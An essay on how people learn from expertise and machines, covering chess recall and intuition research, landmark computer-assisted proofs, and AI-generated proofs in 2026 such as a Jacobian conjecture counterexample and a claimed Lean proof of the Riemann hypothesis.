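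Other results forced changes to the theory. In *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996), Gobet and Simon showed players up to five positions in a row, for five seconds each, and the experts recalled more pieces than a short-term memory of about seven chunks would allow. *Five Seconds or Sixty* (Gobet and Simon, 2000) reports that masters forget little of a position when they do a distracting task before rebuilding it, which is hard to explain if they hold the position only in short-term memory. Gobet and Simon proposed that common chunks grow into templates, which are large patterns with a fixed core and blanks for details that vary. When they repeated the 1973 experiment in *Expert Chess Memory* (1998), they again found the two-second boundary, but masters used substantially larger chunks than the single master tested in 1973.

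### How much calculation adds

Chase and Simon thought that a familiar pattern also brings good moves to mind, but their experiment tested how well players remember positions, not how well they find moves. One way to test the idea is to give experts too little time to calculate and see how much worse they play.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, studied Garry Kasparov's matches against national teams, in which he played four to eight opponents at once. With eight opponents, he had roughly an eighth of the usual time for each move. His rated strength was only slightly lower than in tournaments, so Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition contributes more than looking ahead. After adding four more matches, Gobet put Kasparov's median performance at 2682 on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess, compared with an average rating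 of 2506 for a group of grandmasters in a later experiment.

This performance is impressive, but it comes from one exceptional player, and the middle half of his results spread over about 200 points. He also had some time to calculate. He could play obvious moves at sight and save that time for the few positions that needed it, so the matches don't show how well he would have played on recognition alone.

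Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) used a larger set of games. They compared games from six editions of a Monaco tournament, where top grandmasters had less than 30 seconds per move on average, with games between the same players at about three minutes per move. A computer program counted a move as a blunder if it was worse than the program's own choice by at least the value of one and a half pawns. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in the slow games and 6.85 in the fast ones. In fast games played without seeing the board, they made 7.63, but this wasn't reliably different from 6.85.

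For a grandmaster who makes 40 moves a game, this means about one blunder every five games with plenty of time, and one every three and a half games in fast play. Chabris and Hearst considered the difference substantial and concluded that looking ahead matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed. Gobet, whose own theory was at stake, replied that the players made only 36.5% more blunders despite losing more than five-sixths of their time. He argued that they should have got much worse if their skill depended mainly on calculation. He also objected that the program caught only gross tactical mistakes, although strong players more often lose by accumulating small errors.

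If a player considers three options at every turn, looking one turn further ahead triples the work, so six times as much thinking lets the player look fewer than two turns further ahead. Losing time should therefore cause only a modest loss of quality, even if calculation matters a great deal. This weakens Gobet's main argument, which relies on lost time translating fairly directly into lost quality. Gobet admits that nobody can call the increase in blunders large or small without a numerical prediction from one of the theories, or blunder rates for weaker players to compare it with.

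An experiment can follow the same person from a first idea to a final decision, which tournament records can't. In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) gave chess players tactical problems and compared the move they first preferred with the one they chose after thinking. Players chose better moves after deliberating. eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012) cites the result against the popular advice to trust one's gut. The experiment is the clearest evidence that calculation improves on an expert's intuition. But players can solve tactical problems by calculating, so the experiment probably shows calculation at its most useful.

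Two more recent studies included strategic positions, where players have to make long-term plans. Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition*, tested 34 players and found that weaker players had more trouble with tactics than with strategy, especially under time pressure. The best players chose equally good moves with and without time pressure, which seems to conflict with the 2012 result. However, each group had only about ten players, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from extra time.

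In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with 92 players from the German Chess Association, most of them well below grandmaster level. For each of four positions, players had 15 seconds to enter a move, 45 seconds to add alternatives and four minutes to choose the best. They kept their first idea only 37.3% of the time, and their first ideas were not significantly better than their later ones. Recognition seems to bring the best move to mind first only for very strong players.

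Raab and colleagues also conclude that their players' intuitive choices were no worse than their considered ones, which is hard to reconcile with the averages they report. On a scale where the best move scored 5, quick choices averaged 2.32 and considered choices 2.93. The average rose from 2.22 to 3.11 in tactical positions and from 2.41 to 2.75 in strategic ones. This is what we would expect if calculation helps most with tactics, but four positions are too few to be sure.

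De Groot's central claim still holds, because strong players do find promising moves very quickly. But the evidence contradicts the idea that experts gain little by calculating, at least in tactical positions. Researchers have not settled whether recognition matters more than calculation, and the question may have no general answer, since players use the two together. A player who imagines the board three moves ahead also recognises patterns in that position, and those patterns suggest what to calculate next. Gobet points out that Chase and Simon had already said this, and Chabris and Hearst agree that skilled players need both recognition and calculation.

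### When intuition deserves trust

Firefighters combine intuition and calculation in a similar way. In the 1980s Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how fire commanders decide what to do when they have no time to compare plans. Most commanders considered only one option, though the researchers had expected them to weigh up two. A commander recognised the type of situation, thought of a plan that fitted it and imagined carrying it out. If the plan failed in his imagination, he changed it or moved on to the next most plausible one.

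Klein admired expert intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating its errors. They explored their disagreement in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) and found that they mostly agreed. Both accept Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". If so, intuition can be skilled only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

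Chess meets both conditions. The rules never change, a weakness that loses one game tends to lose others, and players find out within hours whether their judgement was right. Even so, Kahneman and Klein cite estimates that a master needs about 10,000 hours to acquire the skill and knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

Fire commanders have less favorable conditions for developing reliable intuition than chess masters do. A burning building usually gives some warning before it collapses, and commanders see what happens after they decide. But they attend far fewer fires than a master plays games of chess, and some fires are unlike anything they have seen. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around its steel. A commander's experience with house fires could mislead him there, despite his expertise.

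Stock picking fails the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was going to rise, investors would already have bought it and pushed up the price. Stock pickers therefore have no reliable cues to learn through practice, but luck can make them look skilled. If 1,000 people pick stocks by tossing a coin and each has an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 of them will beat it five years in a row. Most of those 31 would probably think they had a talent for it. Stock pickers may also have real skill at something closely related, such as judging whether a company will do well commercially, which makes it harder for them to notice where their expertise ends.

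Feeling sure doesn't help tell these cases apart. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could foresee how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate. Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who had a feeling about which patients were about to develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he infected the patients himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands in between.

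The two conditions are easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Before the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political experts' long-term forecasts, it wasn't obvious that they would do no better than ordinary newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein infer from this failure that the events are unpredictable, but calling an environment irregular because its experts fail risks being circular. They can often give independent reasons, though, as with share prices. The conditions also have some experimental support outside chess. Dane and colleagues (2012), in *When should I trust my gut*, tested people on basketball and on spotting fake designer handbags, and found that intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the subject well.

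### Learning a machine's patterns

If intuition is recognition, these conditions also limit which machine-derived results can become intuitive. A pattern has to recur for people to learn to recognise it. Memorising one entry in an endgame database doesn't help unless other positions share the feature that makes the move work.

People also have to be able to perceive the pattern. Kahneman and Klein argue that people are good at finding simple, reliable cues if they get enough experience and quick feedback. Computers are better at detecting weak cues in large amounts of data and applying them with perfect consistency, which is one reason simple statistical formulas often predict better than clinicians. A network that judges a chess position by adding up thousands of weak cues may therefore be right for reasons that no amount of practice would let a person see. People have studied chess for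 centuries and have probably found most of the obvious patterns, so what a machine adds could well be harder to see than what players already know.

There are exceptions, since experts can use cues that nobody has written down. Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but they couldn't say how. Beth Crandall and her colleagues interviewed them in detail about particular cases and compiled a list of cues. Some of these had never appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. After checking the list with nurses at another hospital, the researchers built a training course around it. Although researchers can't interview the chess program AlphaZero, some are attempting something similar by extracting concepts from it and teaching them to grandmasters.

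The third requirement is practice with feedback. Chess programs make this easy, because a player can try a hundred positions in an afternoon and immediately see which choices were wrong. In mathematics, Lean can reject a false step just as quickly, but it can't assess whether an approach was promising, and mathematicians need intuition most for that judgement. *Expert intuition* points out that some people with long experience never become better than their colleagues, so practice also has to be deliberate.

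Even a pattern that meets all three requirements may suit the machine better than the person. A program might be right to attack in a certain type of position because its search finds the one continuation that works. A player who learned to recognise the position but couldn't find that continuation would lose games by copying the attack. Even a player who could find it might only have learned to guess the program's move. Researchers could check this by changing the position so that the move no longer works.

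## Computer-assisted proofs from 1976 to the early 2020s

Mathematicians have been trying to learn from computer-assisted proofs for about fifty years. In the five cases below, computers did different jobs, people trusted the results for different reasons, and what they learned ranged from almost nothing to the main idea of a proof.

### The four-colour theorem

Every known proof of the four-colour theorem starts from the average number of neighbours per region. Suppose exactly three regions meet at each corner of a map, which mathematicians can arrange without making the map easier to colour. Euler's formula then implies that a map with F regions has an average of 6 − 12/F neighbours per region. For example, a cube has six faces with four neighbours each, and 6 − 12/6 = 4. The average is always below six, so every such map contains a region with two, three, four or five neighbours. Mathematicians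 call these four possibilities an unavoidable set, because every such map contains at least one of them.

A configuration (a region or a group of adjacent regions) is reducible if it cannot occur in the smallest map that needs five colours. A region with three neighbours is reducible. If we merge it with one of them, the map gets smaller, so four colours are enough. When we separate the two again, the three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for the region in the middle. Finding an unavoidable set in which every configuration is reducible proves the theorem.

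In 1879 Alfred Kempe thought he had shown that the short list above was such a set. Suppose a region has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order. Starting from the red neighbour, we collect every region we can reach by passing only through red and green ones. Swapping red and green throughout this chain keeps the colouring valid and frees red for the middle region. This fails if the chain includes the green neighbour, but then the chain separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so we can free blue by swapping blue and yellow in the chain that starts at the blue neighbour. With five neighbours Kempe needed two swaps, and the first can break the chain that the second relies on. Heawood found this mistake eleven years later, according to *A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024).

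The correct proofs replace the five-neighbour region with many larger configurations. They show that these are unavoidable by discharging, a technique Heesch invented. Each region gets a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours, and these charges add up to 12. Regions then pass some of their charge to nearby regions according to fixed rules. The total is still 12, so at least one region ends up with a positive charge. The last step is to show that the neighbourhood of any such region contains one of the configurations.

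Appel and Haken did most of the discharging by hand, with more than 300 rules, and used a computer to show that each of their nearly 1,500 configurations was reducible. In a blog post, *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), a computer scientist who was at Yale when Haken spoke there recalls that Haken could see at a glance whether a configuration was reducible, while the computer took a long time to decide. This skill resembles that of the chess masters, and Haken seems to have acquired it during the work, presumably by seeing the answers for a great many configurations. But readers of the proof could not acquire it from the list of configurations.

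The part of the proof done by hand was at least as hard to check as the computer part, which Tymoczko had objected to. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997), in *The Four-Colour Theorem*, call the hand part extraordinarily complicated and tedious, and they knew of nobody who had independently checked all of it. They started reading the proof in 1993 but soon gave up. Checking reducibility alone would have meant typing descriptions of about 1,400 graphs into a computer. They decided it would be easier, and more fun, to work out their own proof along the same lines, which took them a year.

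Their proof needs only 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. They wrote the argument for unavoidability so formally that a person could check it in a few months and a computer in a few minutes. A computer can therefore check more of this simpler proof than of Appel and Haken's. The proof also provides a faster way to colour maps. Doubling the size of a map multiplies the worst-case running time by about 4, compared with 16 for Appel and Haken's method.

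This still left the risk of a programming error, which running the same program again would not reveal. In *Formal Proof*, Gonthier describes setting out in 2000 to prove part of this program correct using the proof assistant Coq. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether he had stated its correctness properly. He saw no way to settle this except to formalise the entire theorem, which he finished in 2005. A sceptic now needs to read only about 140 lines of definitions to see what the formal theorem means.

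The computation, which covers about 20 million cases for a large configuration, was the easiest part to formalise and took a few months of part-time work. Formalising facts about flat maps that people usually read off a picture took a few years. Gonthier replaced the pictures with "hypermaps", which record how to move from point to point around each region, corner and border. This led him to what he believes is a new definition of when a map fits in the plane, and to a much simpler test for whether a configuration occurs in a map. He had started the project mainly to see what a proof assistant could do, and was surprised to find new mathematics. Casselman (2008) remarks in *About the Cover* that preparing a proof for a computer very often makes the original clearer to people.

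Gonthier's work clarified how the proof fits together, but there is still no short conceptual explanation of why four colours are enough. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998), Thomas admitted that the theorem was "not yet fully understood", although he had helped write the simpler proof. In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026), Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues note that every correct proof still uses a computer. Their list has more than 8,200 configurations, and they see no need for any human to look at it.

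Yet the older proofs guarantee only one place where a map can be reduced, whereas Inoue and colleagues' proof guarantees a number of places that grows in proportion to the size of the map. This leads to a much faster colouring method and may also help with maps on other surfaces. The length of the list is therefore a poor measure of how well people understand the theorem. Inoue and colleagues use a computer where code is easier to understand than a case analysis by hand, so that readers can concentrate on the design of the argument.

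### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal-sized balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, where the balls fill about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. They divided space into cells, which reduced the problem to a single ball and its near neighbours, and represented each arrangement of those neighbours as a graph. A program listed every graph that could come from a denser packing, more than 5,000 of them. Other programs then ruled out each graph by showing that no balls could be arranged that way.

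The proof also relies on about a thousand inequalities, each of which has to hold for a whole range of distances. A computer can't test infinitely many values one at a time, so it works with intervals. If one quantity lies between 1 and 2 and another between 3 and 4, their sum lies between 4 and 6. To prove that an expression is always negative, the program calculates an upper bound for it over the whole range. If the bound isn't negative, the program cuts the range in half and repeats the calculation on each half.

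Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that twelve referees worked on the proof for years, until they were exhausted and quit. The editors of a journal issue on the proof, quoted in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, explain that most of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar. The referees found no serious error in what they checked and were 99% certain that the proof was correct, but they couldn't vouch for all of it. The full proof appeared only in 2006.

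By then Hales had started Flyspeck, a project to check the proof with proof assistants instead of referees. It finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years, and produced about half a million lines of code. In *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), Hales, Adams and colleagues report that they corrected hundreds of small errors and a more significant one. They don't claim to have verified the 1998 proof, because they had rewritten so much of it. They used two proof assistants and had to translate the statement about the list of graphs from one to the other by hand. Hales considers this translation the weakest part of the project.

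Much of the rewriting was new mathematics. As Hales made the old text more precise, it grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way to divide space, and Hales adopted it. This made the text much shorter but left more for the computer to do, and the list of graphs eventually grew to 18,762. Hales also used Gonthier's hypermaps. Until shortly before the end of the project, whenever he considered whether to improve the proof or formalise the version he had, he judged that improving it would help more.

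The rewritten proof contains an inequality about packings of balls of radius 1. Each neighbour of a central ball gets a score, which falls steadily from 1 if the balls touch to 0 if their centres are 2.52 apart. The scores never add up to more than 12, which implies, for example, that at most 12 balls can touch the central one. Hales and colleagues point out that the inequality also solved two other open problems about packings. People can state this result and build on it, even though they rely on a computer to know that it is true.

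### Colouring Pythagorean triples

A Pythagorean triple consists of three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that this is impossible in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*. Such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

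A computer can check a successful colouring up to 7,824 in a second. Proving that none exists up to 7,825 means ruling out 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with 2,356 digits. Heule and colleagues used SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of conditions at once. A solver might start by making 3 and 4 red, which forces 5 to be blue. If it then makes 12 blue, 13 has to be red because 5, 12 and 13 form a triple. When these choices lead to a contradiction, the solver can reject every colouring that includes them.

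The human contribution was to make the search manageable. If a number appears in only one triple, it can always be coloured so that the triple is not all one colour, so that triple can be dropped. By repeating this step, Heule and colleagues reduced the number of relevant numbers from 6,494 to 3,745. They then split the problem into a million parts, which 800 processor cores solved in about two days.

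The solver's record of its reasoning takes up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues verified it with another program and published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can reconstruct the record. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a further check that used a formally verified checker and took 2,608 days of processor time. The result therefore seems very secure, provided the conditions given to the solver correctly express the original problem.

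Heule and colleagues describe such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. Their length is only part of the reason. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) contrasts the two-colour proof by Heule and colleagues, almost all of which came from a computer, with one in which the computer only confirmed a lemma in a human strategy. A reader of the four-colour proof can learn why it is enough to check a certain list of configurations, but the strategy in the two-colour proof is little more than trying everything efficiently. Heule and colleagues conjecture that any larger number of colours also fails eventually, but their proof suggests no argument for three. People mainly learned from it how to organise a large search.

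### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked people who work on formal proofs to check a proof written without a computer. It proved a difficult theorem about objects called liquid vector spaces. Scholze and Dustin Clausen needed the theorem for a theory they were developing, which would let mathematicians use more algebra in problems about continuous quantities. Scholze still had some doubts about his proof, and Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* explains that nobody else knew the field well enough to vouch for it.

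*Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) contrasts this with Flyspeck, since Scholze wanted to convince himself, whereas Hales wanted to convince the world. A reader's comment on that blog post says the "experiment" was to see whether Lean could handle mathematics at the research frontier. A group led by Johan Commelin wrote a blueprint that broke the proof into small lemmas, then built the definitions and proved the lemmas in Lean. After half a year they had confirmed the part that worried Scholze most, and they finished verifying the whole theorem in July 2022.

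In a June 2021 post on the Xena blog, Scholze explained what he had learned from the check. The argument had needed only minor corrections, although one of them had worried him for a day. He also said that when he asked for the check, he had not understood why his proof worked. The proof takes a detour from the real numbers through a more complicated number system, and he had not seen why this was necessary. For one lemma, the formalisers had to work through a lot of convex geometry, the study of shapes that contain the straight line between any two of their points. This made Scholze realise that the detour turns a non-convex problem over the real numbers into a convex problem over the integers.

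Scholze, not Lean, came up with this idea, while other people were writing out details that he might never have examined on paper. Only he could observe the change in his understanding, and people often misjudge such changes in themselves. But he could state the idea in a sentence and ask other mathematicians whether they had seen it before, which someone with only a feeling of understanding could not have done.

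### Predicting a knot's signature

In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Alex Davies and colleagues used a neural network to find a new theorem about knots. A knot, in mathematics, is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians describe knots with invariants, which are quantities that don't change when one bends the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Others are geometric, because the space around most knots has a natural geometry with a definite volume and lengths. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) explains that mathematicians' intuition about a connection between the two kinds was too vague to lead to a result.

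Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it was right for 78% of the knots in the test set and otherwise off by 2, the smallest possible error because knot signatures are always even. This was much better than random guessing and strongly suggested that the signature was related to the geometric invariants.

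The network's predictions did not show what the relationship was. To narrow it down, Davies and colleagues measured how much the output changed when each input changed slightly, a technique known as saliency or attribution. A few inputs mattered far more than the rest. The most important were the meridional and longitudinal translations, which are roughly the distances, in the knot's natural geometry, once around the strand and once along the whole loop.

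The mathematicians on the team combined these quantities into a new one, the slope. They conjectured that the slope is close to twice the signature, with an error limited by the volume. This held in several large collections of knots, but they then managed to construct knots for which it failed. They fixed it by bringing in another geometric quantity with high saliency, the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot has a very narrow part. They proved that there is a constant c such that, for every knot with this type of geometry,

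|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³.

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* points out that the network's success plays no role in the proof. The proof was necessary because the first conjecture had counterexamples even though it had passed every test on existing data.

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Davis (2021) argued that Davies and colleagues had significantly overstated the importance of their method, and that some of the popular press had done so wildly. He thought an ordinary statistical analysis would probably have been enough for the knot theorem. The network played a larger role in Davies and colleagues' other main result, in representation theory, but Davis thought this was similar to what experimental mathematicians had done for decades. He also found it misleading to say that the network guides intuition, because he thought it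 mainly marks many possible conjectures as false and a few as worth studying.

Later work gives him some support. *KAN* (2024) reports that a different type of network, with far fewer adjustable numbers, is more accurate on the same problem. It also finds that the signature depends mostly on the meridional translation, but ranks the translation's two components in the opposite order from Davies and colleagues, so saliency seems to be a rough guide. *Narrowing the Gap between Combinatorial and Hyperbolic Knot Invariants via Deep Learning* (2022) looks for similar relationships using both networks and linear regression, a standard statistical method.

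None of this shows that anyone would have found the theorem without the network, but Davis is probably right that a simpler tool could have done the same job. He questions how much credit deep learning deserves, but this doesn't cast doubt on what the mathematicians learned, because they stated and proved the theorem themselves. A program that filters out most conjectures and leaves a few good ones does help people decide what to think about, whether or not we call that guiding their intuition.

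### What the cases have in common

In these cases, people mostly learned by reworking an argument so that a machine could check it, as Gonthier, Hales and Scholze did, or by using a machine's output as a hint and then finding their own proof, as Davies and colleagues did. Readers of the Pythagorean triples proof could do neither, because it contained no human argument to rework and did not single out a few quantities to investigate. This suggests that a machine's proof is easier to learn from if it has a structure above the level of individual cases.

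Five cases can show that these routes exist, but not how often they succeed. If Davies and colleagues had trained their network on unrelated quantities and found nothing, few people would have heard about it. We also don't know what these mathematicians would have learned without machines. Scholze, for instance, might have found his idea while preparing a lecture course.

The successes also took a lot of expert time. Flyspeck took 20 work-years for a single theorem, and its code is about half a million lines long. The formal proof of the Riemann Hypothesis released in November 2026 has 17 million lines, by Understanding AI's count.

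## Proofs written by AI in 2026

The people who proved the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture spent years on their proofs and learned a lot of mathematics along the way. In 2026 AI models began to write entire proofs of famous open problems, sometimes with a formal version that Lean could check, so a proof could be written and even fully checked before anyone understood it.

### Tao's five stages

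Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, spoke about this at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on the lecture, Tao (2026) asks what mathematicians want when they say they want to solve problems. He starts with the simplest answer, as many solutions as possible, and adds a requirement each time his answer would allow something mathematicians don't want.

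Generated solutions can be wrong, and every mathematician with a public email address already receives a stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, so somebody has to verify them. Nobody may be able to explain a proof even after it is verified, so mathematicians also need an exposition they can learn from. The next stage is acceptance, when other mathematicians digest the result and use it in their own work. Finally, they incorporate it into the standard theory of the field, where textbooks present it with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable.

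So far, AI models have sped up generating and verifying proofs the most, so Tao expects proofs to pile up faster than people can write them up, referee them or work them into textbooks. He saw early signs of this on a website that collects Erdős's problems. The site already had dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many were probably correct, but often no expert had volunteered to vouch for them, and some submitters admitted they weren't qualified to.

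Tao complains that when AI models write the exposition too, they often explain trivial steps at length and hurry past the new ones. He expects this to improve, but worries that a text can also be too polished. People who write up a difficult argument leave traces of the difficulty, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Tao calls these traces "natural friction", and readers use them to decide where to slow down. If an AI model removes them along with the typos, the text is hard to learn from even though it reads easily.

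Tao's example is a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that Tao covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. But Tao is an unusual reader, and students who gave up on Bourgain's papers might have preferred more polish. An author could also say which steps are hard, but if no person has worked through the proof, it isn't clear who would know.

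### A counterexample anyone can check

In July 2026 Fable, an AI model from Anthropic, produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. Every such map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures roughly how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map sends points near it to different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map sends any two points to different places, however far apart they are.

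The ramp of a multi-storey car park shows why this isn't obvious. Nearby points on the ramp lie above different spots on the ground, but points one full turn apart lie above the same spot. The conjecture was, in effect, that this can't happen with polynomials.

The counterexample turns x, y and z into three new numbers P, Q and R:

P = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

Q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

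R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. This gives P = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, Q = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 and R = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Reversing the signs of x and y leaves P unchanged and reverses the signs of Q and R, so the third point also goes to (−1/4, 0, 0).

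The determinant is −2 everywhere. A computer algebra program can confirm this at once, and a substitution makes it manageable by hand. For x ≠ 0, let u = 1 + xy and v = R/x. Then

x²P = u + u² − vu³

xQ = 2 + 4u − 3vu²

R = vx.

If we treat P, Q and R as functions of x, u and v, every term containing u or v cancels in their determinant, leaving 2/x³. Changing from x, y and z to x, u and v contributes a factor of −x³, so the full determinant is −2. It must also be −2 where x = 0, because it is a polynomial and therefore continuous.

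Anyone who can differentiate can therefore verify the result in a few minutes, without Lean. But the check makes the example look like a fluke. The determinant of three polynomials of degree seven can have degree 18, so 1,329 of its coefficients have to be zero, while the three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao made this point in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, although he miscalculated the 1,329 as 1,299. He concluded that a brute-force search was unlikely to find such a map.

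### How Tao explained it

Other people had already explained the example in geometric terms. In his post of 21 July, Tao tried to do so with as little algebraic geometry and as few unexplained coincidences as possible.

He built the map by multiplying polynomials. The product of a linear polynomial L = as + bt and a quadratic one M = cs² + dst + et² is a cubic with the coefficients ac, ad + bc, ae + bd and be. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them can be L if M is the product of the other two. Three different pairs therefore give the same cubic, which is why the map can send three points to the same point.

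One complication is that doubling L and halving M leaves the product unchanged, so each cubic really comes from infinitely many pairs. To remove this freedom, Tao required that

a²e − abd + b²c = 1.

The left-hand side, the resultant, is zero exactly when L and M share a root. Multiplying L by a number and dividing M by it multiplies the resultant by that number, so if L and M have no common root, exactly one such rescaling satisfies the condition.

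The same condition prevents nearby pairs from having the same product. Since the resultant isn't zero, the root of L is not a root of M. A small change in the coefficients moves the roots only a little, so someone who knows the product and roughly where the root of L was can tell which root of the cubic belongs to L. Pairs that are far apart can still have the same product, just as different levels of the car-park ramp can be above the same spot on the ground.

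The conjecture, however, is about maps that accept any three numbers, whereas these pairs consist of five numbers that have to satisfy an equation. Tao reduced the number of dimensions to three by keeping only the pairs for which the coefficient of s²t in the product is 1, so that ad + bc = 1. Usually a set defined by two such equations is curved in a way that no polynomial change of coordinates can straighten out, but this one can be straightened:

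- If a is not 0, then b and c can be anything. The equation ad + bc = 1 determines d, and the resultant equation determines e.
- If a is 0, the equations become bc = 1 and b²c = 1. Then b and c both have to be 1, and d and e can be anything.

Each value of a therefore leaves two numbers free, so the set is a stack of flat planes. Tao showed how the planes fit together by setting b = 1 + ay and c = 1 − (3/2)ay + a²z. Then d and e are also polynomials in a, y and z, and every choice of these three numbers gives exactly one allowed pair. Writing the other three coefficients of the product in terms of a, y and z gives Fable's map, apart from constant factors.

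In the original example, the point (−1/4, 0, 0) stands for the cubic s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2), and the three points that map to it correspond to the three choices of linear factor. Nearby pairs have different products, so the determinant is never zero. A polynomial that is never zero over the complex numbers must be constant, which is why the non-constant terms in the determinant cancel.

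There are essentially three ways to restrict the cubics to three dimensions, and only the one Tao used gives a set that can be straightened. He could confirm this by calculation but still had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. The conjecture also remains open for two variables.

This is a clear success by the earlier definition of understanding, because a reader of the post can ask whether products of other polynomials give more counterexamples, which isn't an obvious question from the formulas alone. Tao used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations, so a person and a machine can also digest a result together. But this was a favourable case, because the result fits on three lines and specialists could start looking for its structure immediately.

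### More proofs than readers

The Jacobian counterexample was one of several results that year. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, recall that in May an AI disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which had been open for 80 years. Erdős had conjectured that, among n points in the plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n.

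In September OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. This started a heated dispute about how much of the work people had done and how much AI had done. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed that, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it from outside. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes this result as stronger than OpenAI's.

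Their paper is 79 pages long, short enough for a specialist to read. But its verification was incomplete when Hindustan Times reported on it in *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, because the authors had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends. A proof short enough to read can therefore be available before the evidence that it is correct, although with AI-written proofs the evidence often comes first.

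OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts put more strain on the later stages. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) reports that he downloaded all the formal proofs and found them internally consistent, though he understood none of them. This check can't confirm every paper's main theorem, because Kevin Buzzard found that some of the code doesn't state it. If journals sent every manuscript to two referees, they would need 1,444 reports from volunteers who get little credit for writing them. Tao had predicted this type of backlog in August.

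### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. Exactly 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. Mathematicians have known since the late 19th century that there are roughly n/log n primes below n. If true, the hypothesis would limit how far the actual count can differ from a refined version of this estimate.

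In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected this question to the zeta function. When the real part of s is greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians can extend it to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion of these other zeros, all with real part 1/2, but there are infinitely many more.

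On 20 November, the same day as the Navier–Stokes paper, Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he believed he had found a proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The note came with about 17 million lines of Lean but no mathematical paper. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), the work lasted from 6 October to 16 November.

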